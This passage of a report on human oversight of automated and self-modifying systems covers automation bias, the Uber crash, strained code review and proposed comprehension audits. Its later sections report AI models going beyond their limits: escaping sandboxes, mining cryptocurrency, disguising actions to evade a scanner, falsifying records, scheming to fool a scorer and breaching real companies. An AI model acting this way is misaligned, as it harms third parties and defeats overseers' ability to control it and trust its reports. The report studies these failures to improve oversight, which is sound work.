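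Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this and many later studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. They also reviewed automation bias, in which people use a machine's advice as a substitute for checking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people flying a simulated aircraft with only their instruments responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events. Others, who had the same accurate instruments and a computer aid that failed to mention these events, responded correctly to 59 per cent.

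Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second supervisor may therefore add less than developers expect. Two supervisors who each miss 20 per cent of faults will both miss only 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same faults because both trust the same screen.

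The psychologist Neville Moray thought it was often unfair to call supervisors complacent. Someone with several jobs to do should look less often at a machine that seldom fails, and will sometimes miss a failure even with the best possible schedule of checks. This is a good defence only if the supervisor knows how often the machine fails. With a self-modifying system, his estimate comes from earlier versions. If the system gets worse without any visible sign, a schedule that was sensible in spring may be much too relaxed by autumn, and he will have no reason to change it.

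### When the law requires a supervisor

Many governments require a person to oversee the algorithms they use to help make decisions about benefits, bail or policing. Ben Green, a scholar of algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in the 2022 version of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He found that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. As a result, requiring human oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable without correcting it. Agencies and vendors get a false sense of security, and can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

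Green's objection holds even when staff catch some errors, because an agency that overestimates how many they catch may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise reject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and an agency would refuse to use anything that was wrong in more than 5 per cent. The agency assumes that its staff will catch 60 per cent of the errors, which would leave 4 per cent of cases wrong, so it adopts the algorithm. In fact they catch 20 per cent, which leaves 8 per cent of cases wrong, and the agency would have rejected the algorithm if it had measured how well its staff performed.

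Green therefore wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public review, before they adopt an algorithm. His own evidence concerns officials who use government algorithms, most of which do not modify themselves, but developers who rely too much on oversight make the same mistake.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still developing the system, so it employed a driver to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

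The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Uber had not designed the software to consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed the classification several times. With each change, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

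The software detected a likely collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second because Uber had programmed it to do so to prevent hard braking at false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit at 39 miles per hour. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the encounter, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

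Uber could accept these limitations only because it expected the driver to make up for them. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

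The board also blamed Uber for not assessing its risks properly, not supervising its drivers and not doing enough about their complacency. Uber had originally put two people in each car but had cut this to one some months earlier. The drivers were its main safeguard, and its cameras recorded them, so it could have found out whether they were watching the road, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

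The crash illustrates Wiener's argument about timing. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even with her hands on the wheel, the driver could have done very little after the alert. Relying on her as a backup could work only if she noticed Herzberg without the car's help, at night, on a quiet road, in a car that usually drove itself without trouble.

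The Uber accident shows that a supervising driver can be a weak safeguard even when the system does not modify itself on the road. Engineers changed the system's learned parts between drives, so the accident is not evidence about parameter drift or feedback loops. Nor does it show that supervision must fail, since a second person, regular checks of the recordings or the Volvo's own brakes might each have saved Herzberg. Uber later restored the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention while they drove.

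Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits only partly here, because the driver could have watched the road but chose to watch her phone. Still, most of the legal responsibility fell on the overseer, which resembles the outcome Green describes.

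### How developers supervise software agents

In *Green*, a University of Michigan notice, Hindi (2025) reports Green's remark that human overseers often have a tight schedule and "many cases to review". Programmers are now in that position because software agents can write code much faster than people can read it.

In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used such agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put a good deal of effort into oversight before an agent started. They listed things it must not delete, drew up plans with it, and divided the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed what it had produced, but many used something easier than reading all the code:

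- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, even though the agent sometimes wrote the tests.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," he said.

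Some developers reviewed code more strictly, and one insisted on reading and approving every line. But each time an agent fixed a mistake, it might also have changed something else, so a careful reviewer had to start the review again. Developers also found the code harder to understand because they had not written it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness, which seems fair. But each habit is a proxy for what the developer wants to know, and works only while the two agree. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if their answers matched. This check is reasonable if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents built on similar models may well make the same one. The study is small, and its participants mostly gave agents short tasks, so it cannot show how common the habits are or how people supervise an agent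 that works for days.

### Twice as many changes

A much larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), measured what happens to review when a whole company writes more code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

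The main figures from He and colleagues cover the 564 developers who had been active in at least three months. These developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase was due to AI. The researchers compared developers before and after they adopted the tools, adjusted for changes that affected everybody, and estimated that AI increased pull requests by a factor of about 1.46. But reviewers' workload depends on the total number of pull requests, whatever caused the increase.

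Suppose a team has 50 hours for review. It can spend 30 minutes on each of 100 changes, but only about 14 minutes on each of 209. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If every change were the median size, review time per line would fall from 51 seconds to 14.

The company had more reviewers by the end, but also more people writing code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. The table applies these ratios, and the shares of pull requests that received each kind of review, to a team that starts with 100 pull requests and 50 reviewer hours. It assumes that each reviewer's hours stayed the same and that the starting shares describe early 2025.

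| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Hours for review | 50 | 75 |
| Minutes for each | 30 | 15 |
| Received an automated review | 19 | 260 |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Received no human review | 11 | 99 |

In this example, people comment on more pull requests than before, but nine times as many changes go in without human review. At the company itself, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. None of this showed up in the target, which counted merged pull requests equally whether or not anybody had read them.

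Open-source projects provide similar evidence. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for code people wrote without AI.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied projects run by prominent AI developers and other large organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code among ordinary contributors fell to 36 per cent of its earlier level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written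 the same number of comments on that much code, the rate would have fallen to 35 per cent. The comment and output figures come from somewhat different sets of code, but they suggest that human attention stayed about the same while the amount of code grew.

### Whether quality held

He et al. found that the share of pull requests reverting an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if reviewers were missing more faults. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

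Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code, either. Pull requests with the company's AI label were no less likely to receive a human review than others by the same person in the same month, allowing for size. They also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without detected AI use, as they had in early 2024. Automated reviewers may also catch faults that people would miss.

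A flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence against faults that take time to find, because people revert a faulty change only after they notice the fault. Suppose that 2 per cent of changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults, so they revert 1 per cent of changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4 per cent and people notice only a quarter of the faults, they still revert 1 per cent, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

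Developers can also repair a faulty change without reverting it. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. They did not have the company's records of reported faults, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They acknowledge that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain. Their study also covers only ten months after the target, whereas the bug behind Facebook's ranking fault had no noticeable effect for about two years.

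### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic

The company in that study sells software to other businesses. Review matters more at an AI laboratory, where the code that people approve may train or test the next model. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Bodkin and colleagues discuss Anthropic's figures for research, which use a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent.

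Anthropic reports these figures about itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. The share of code does not measure how important or difficult the code was, or how closely a person specified it. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic therefore relies on a human supervisor for that 26 per cent, but the figure does not show whether the supervisor understood the work they approved.

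There are signs that some supervisors don't understand the work they approve. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. One of its employees described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has said that at the company's current stage of adoption, people manage by exception, stepping in only when something seems wrong, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. However, these are remarks by a few people, and nobody has published a measurement of how well a laboratory's staff understand what they approve.

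### Auditing what developers understand

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a way to obtain such a measurement. A comprehension audit would test the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis:

1. Independent auditors with enough technical knowledge choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They choose some at random and others because something suggests that nobody looked closely.
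2. They study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect.
4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory may not release anything that depends on the contribution until the team has remedied the gap. Repeated failures lead to a rollback of affected releases.

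If a share *p* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. With 17 audits, that chance is 99 per cent if a quarter of contributions would fail, but 58 per cent if only 5 per cent would. Reaching 99 per cent in the second case would take 90 audits. Random audits are therefore better at finding a general loss of understanding than a few isolated gaps.

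Experiments give some reason to think that audits would help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI impaired the understanding of programmers learning a new software library, and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Reviewers need these skills, so a laboratory that tests for them might notice the decline that Bainbridge predicted.

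No laboratory has tried the audits yet. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for access or income may hesitate to fail it, and a laboratory may weaken the rules if it fears its competitors. Understanding also does not guarantee that anyone will act on a doubt. For example, OpenAI overruled the testers who thought its GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

The proposal has a larger gap for self-modifying systems. Bodkin and colleagues do not expect contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do this reliably. A team could therefore pass by explaining its code, data and reward signals without knowing what the model had learned from them. The exemption is reasonable, since every team would otherwise fail, but it covers the part of the system that changes itself.

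## Models under development that acted outside their limits, 2025–2026

A laboratory that cannot explain what its model has learned can still try to limit what the model can do. In 2025 and 2026, several laboratories trained and tested models behind barriers meant to limit them, and later found that the models had acted outside those barriers.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

Companies train agents largely by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's answers, but an agent learns from whole attempts at a task. The agent makes many attempts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can run commands. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training makes the steps in the higher-scoring attempts more likely, and the changed model's next attempts become new training data.

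A model's training score usually depends on its result and not on how it got there, so training can reward a shortcut as much as an honest solution. If 60 honest attempts and one shortcut succeed at a task, the shortcut is one of 61 successes that training reinforces. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, only the shortcut succeeds, and training reinforces only cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks with such defects contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers want.

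Most of the incidents below happened during evaluations, when a model's weights stay fixed. The models were therefore not changing themselves at the time, but they still had whatever tendencies training had already reinforced.

Laboratories relied on sandboxes, prompt instructions, monitoring, and tests before wider use. Evaluations of hacking skills depended unusually heavily on the sandbox because, to measure the most a model can do, developers switch off the filters that normally block attacks and tell the model to attack something. After its own incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

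### Unauthorised computing by Alibaba's ROME

The researchers who trained the programming agent ROME on Alibaba's cloud assumed that its sandbox would confine whatever it ran. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer during reinforcement learning and used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested or needed for its tasks.

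The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged a burst of violations early one morning. The researchers suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the agent had started the activity. *Let It Flow* does not report the date, how long detection took, or whether the team halted training. In response, the researchers created tasks with hidden security pitfalls and examples of how to complete them safely, and used both in further training.

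The matching timestamps and logged commands are good evidence that the agent was responsible, but why it acted this way is less clear. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, yet mining cryptocurrency would not obviously raise a score on a programming task. To show that training had reinforced the behaviour, they would need to compare how often it happened early and late in a run.

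### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company allowed limited internal use of the model, relying on its existing evaluations to reveal bad behaviour beforehand and on a sandbox and instructions to limit the model's actions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one task taken from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at this point, but after about an hour this one found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results on GitHub.

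In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions and wrote in its comments that it was avoiding the scanner. OpenAI observed that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

OpenAI noticed these problems itself and paused internal use, but gives no dates for either. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it.

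OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too low for one of them, a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that its agents had been involved in an attack on another company.

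### The Hugging Face breach

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI assumed that the agents' sandboxes isolated them from the internet and from one another, but the agents all installed software from the same internal service.

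The agents used this service to leave messages for one another, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

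Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, in which case the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

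OpenAI had several earlier chances to recognise the problem. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no halt |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that is using a message board | On-call staff advise that they need not stop the run |
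| 5 July | The shared service has failed, and responders find an unauthorised user and administrator-level changes | They rebuild the service, and evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face has disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run | They stop the active runs, and connect them with Hugging Face the next day |

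Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents, but did not know which model was behind them (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models 12 days after the agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service and nine days after they began breaking into Hugging Face.

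Shutting down the research model and its derivatives also took time. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work with the model's family. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had overlooked. Stopping the model did not remove what its agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

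### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training records for the origin of the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as frequent, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, became much more common. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights over its environment, changed the time and received a reward.

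Impossible tasks also played a large part during the evaluation. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other.

Of these incidents, the breach has the strongest evidence that changes in a model during training contributed to its later behaviour. The behaviour became more common as training went on, and OpenAI identified rewards that would have encouraged it. But OpenAI made these measurements itself, after the breach, and METR's investigation excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

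METR's investigation had other limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

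About 7 per cent of those transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the falsifications METR saw were small tests, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

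Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. METR later found that agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They joined the attack because they expected it to help the other agents on the board.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic checked its own evaluations for similar breaches. It had told Claude that each exercise was a simulation without internet access. Both Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left internet access open.

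In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did when they reached real systems instead:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
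- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. In the hour or so before the registry removed it, 15 real systems ran the package. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

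None of this was discovered while it was happening. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

The review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

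The first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of including one. But when Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Harmful runs had been rare mainly because the situation was rare. Anthropic's tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

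### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company argued that Claude had been wrong about its surroundings but had done what the exercise asked.

Anthropic withdrew that reading after further experiments. It restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run, with more obvious evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company called this biased reasoning and described the model as reckless. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed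 based on what Claude had written.

The experiments also undermined an encouraging result. In July, Anthropic had noted that only its newest model stopped after recognising that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted that run from different points, the model continued its attack in most cases.

Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

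Anthropic could not find a single cause of the incidents in its training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as they progressed. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. Rewarding cheating can therefore make a model more likely to misbehave in these ways, but the experiment cannot show that it caused the incidents.

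### What the laboratories paused

In February 2026, while Mythos Preview was still in training, Anthropic staff noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. They rolled the model back three days, to a version that had not learned these behaviors, and changed the training environments before continuing.

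By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards open to cheating. It reinstated these only after they had been fixed. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use.

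After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review.

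OpenAI had also paused AI training for two weeks, Forlini reported on 18 August (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The company later imposed its strictest security requirements on Astra, its next family of models. It said a significant number of Astra workloads would remain paused until it moved them to environments that met those requirements.

OpenAI also changed its procedure so that staff responding to a serious alarm should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, responders had let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But earlier alarms had also reached staff, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra warning.

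### Human error or a fault in the model

There is a strong case that these were security failures by people. Anthropic's environments should have been closed to the internet but were not, and the company believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if they had been. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for a shared service, and resumed its evaluations two days after finding that someone had taken control of that service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

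The models were also roughly following their evaluation instructions, which were to attack something. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond its task. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its programming product Codex cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise by more than 99 per cent. On this view, the companies need better network security and should not draw conclusions about machines escaping their makers.

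Monitoring also failed for human reasons. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had ended. OpenAI's alarms worked, but the people who answered them did not recognise what the agents' messages meant.

Human error does not explain why some models behaved worse than others under the same conditions. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took the harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI itself describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

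A sandbox can also become inadequate without anybody changing it. The sandbox that OpenAI's long-horizon model got past had contained earlier models because they gave up. Developers who had tested it with those models would have had evidence that it worked, but that evidence stopped applying once training produced a more persistent model. They should have retested the sandbox, so this is still partly a human error, but training can reintroduce it with every new version.

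OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, in the narrow sense used in this report. Its staff had found and closed one way out of the sandbox, but the agents found another within two days of restarting. The company could still shut the models down and eventually did. Anthropic's safeguards also failed to keep Claude within its exercises, but Anthropic's staff did not try to correct the problem for months because they did not know about it.

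## How the loss of control was recognised

Anthropic's staff discovered their models' break-ins only by searching old transcripts. The table below compares this with the other cases, grouped by what mainly revealed the problem: an implausibly good score, a visible accident, a slow change in a measure, a report from outside the team, or a later audit.

| Case | What developers watched | What revealed the trouble | Who noticed | Detection delay | Remedy |
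|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO's rule H59 | Rules and their worth | A worth of 999 | Lenat | Not reported | Code that rules could not edit |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on a check for made-up results | A perfect score | The researchers | Not reported | Inspection of the archive; no full cure reported |
| X-15-3 | Flight path, instruments, radio reports | Poor response, then a spin | The pilot | About two minutes | None in time |
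| Bursting controllers | The output | Violent oscillation | Operators | Perhaps a week | Varied input, or a pause in adaptation |
| Tay | Filtered output | Racist posts | Anyone reading Twitter | Hours | Shutdown |
| Ofria's organisms | Replication rate in a test | A rising rate outside the test | Ofria | Not reported | Checks along lines of descent |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Interactions and daily users | Surveys, complaints, internal research | Users, publishers, researchers | About half a year | New weights, over three years |
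| Facebook's ranking fault | Views of demoted posts | A surge of misinformation | Engineers | About two years | A repair, five months later |
| ChatGPT's goblins | General tests and complaints | Word counts | A safety researcher | Unknown | Changes to rewards and training data |
| Sakana AI's CUDA kernels | Speed and correctness tests | Wrong results | Outside users | Days after the announcement | Stronger tests |
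| GPT-4o update | Test questions and users' ratings | Flattery | Users and OpenAI | Three days | Rollback |
| ROME | The sandbox | Firewall alerts | Alibaba Cloud | Not reported | Further training |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym agents | The sandbox and security alerts | Hugging Face's disclosure and an alert | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days after they reached the internet | Shutdown of the model |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | A sample of transcripts | A review of past runs | Anthropic | Up to seven months | Pauses and live monitors |

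The delays are approximate, and five are missing because developers often cannot say when a departure began. In about half of the cases, the trouble appeared outside the area the developers were mainly watching.

### What each signal can reveal

An implausibly good score is most useful as a warning sign with self-editing programs and bred populations, because each rule or variant has a score and a loophole can make it jump. A loophole that adds only a little to the score won't stand out, and drift in a controller such as the MH-96 can't be detected this way because the controller had no score. In a user feedback loop, the company is usually hoping for a rising score, so a rise may not raise suspicion. Recognising an implausible score also requires an independent idea of what is plausible, which Sakana AI seems to have lacked when it announced its CUDA kernels.

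Accidents can reveal any kind of self-modification whose effects eventually become large enough to see. By then the harm may be irreversible, as it was for Adams. An accident can also remove the evidence of its cause, as when a burst corrects an adaptive controller's estimates.

Monitoring for gradual change in a measure suits models that a company retrains on feedback, but somebody has to choose the right measure and baseline. For example, an alarm might sound whenever an unwanted behaviour becomes 5 per cent more common than in the previous version. If the behaviour becomes 3 per cent more common with each version, the alarm never sounds, even though the behaviour is twice as common after 24 versions. An alarm with the same threshold that compares each version with the original would sound at the second update. Neither alarm would detect parameter drift that has not yet affected the output.

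Outsiders are good at finding faults in systems that learn from the public because they use them in ways the developers did not try. But they can rarely tell whether the weights, the instructions or the ranking rules have changed. They also cannot observe a system that stays inside a laboratory, and they may not notice even when it gets out, as happened at two of the organisations that Claude broke into.

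A later audit can find any kind of change, even one with no visible effect, if someone has kept accurate records. This is hard to ensure when a system can write to its own records, as H59 could. Someone also has to order the audit, and Anthropic did so only after OpenAI's disclosure.

### Noticing is not yet recognising

To recognise a loss of control, a person must do more than notice something odd. They must also conclude that the system has left its intended limits and that the usual corrections are not bringing it back. According to OpenAI, the behaviour behind the breach began in May, and its staff noticed some of it then. Even in July, staff who had investigated their own agents did not realise whom the agents had attacked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the staff found out when they asked for their credentials to be revoked and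 learned that this had already happened.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan has studied how an organisation can look at warnings for years without acting on them. Her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger popularised the term "normalization of deviance", which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as the process by which departures from norms become ingrained in an organisation. Challenger broke up in 1986 after seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters. NASA had known for years that hot gas eroded these seals. Each time they found erosion, engineers acknowledged a possible danger, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk. They then used the shuttle's next safe return as evidence in the following review, so they came to compare each anomaly with what they had last accepted instead of with the original standard.

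In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam came off the fuel tank and struck the craft, another fault it had long known about. Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated. *System Effects*, her later comparison of the two accidents, describes the warnings as engineers saw them at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine that it seemed to confirm that the shuttle was working as predicted.

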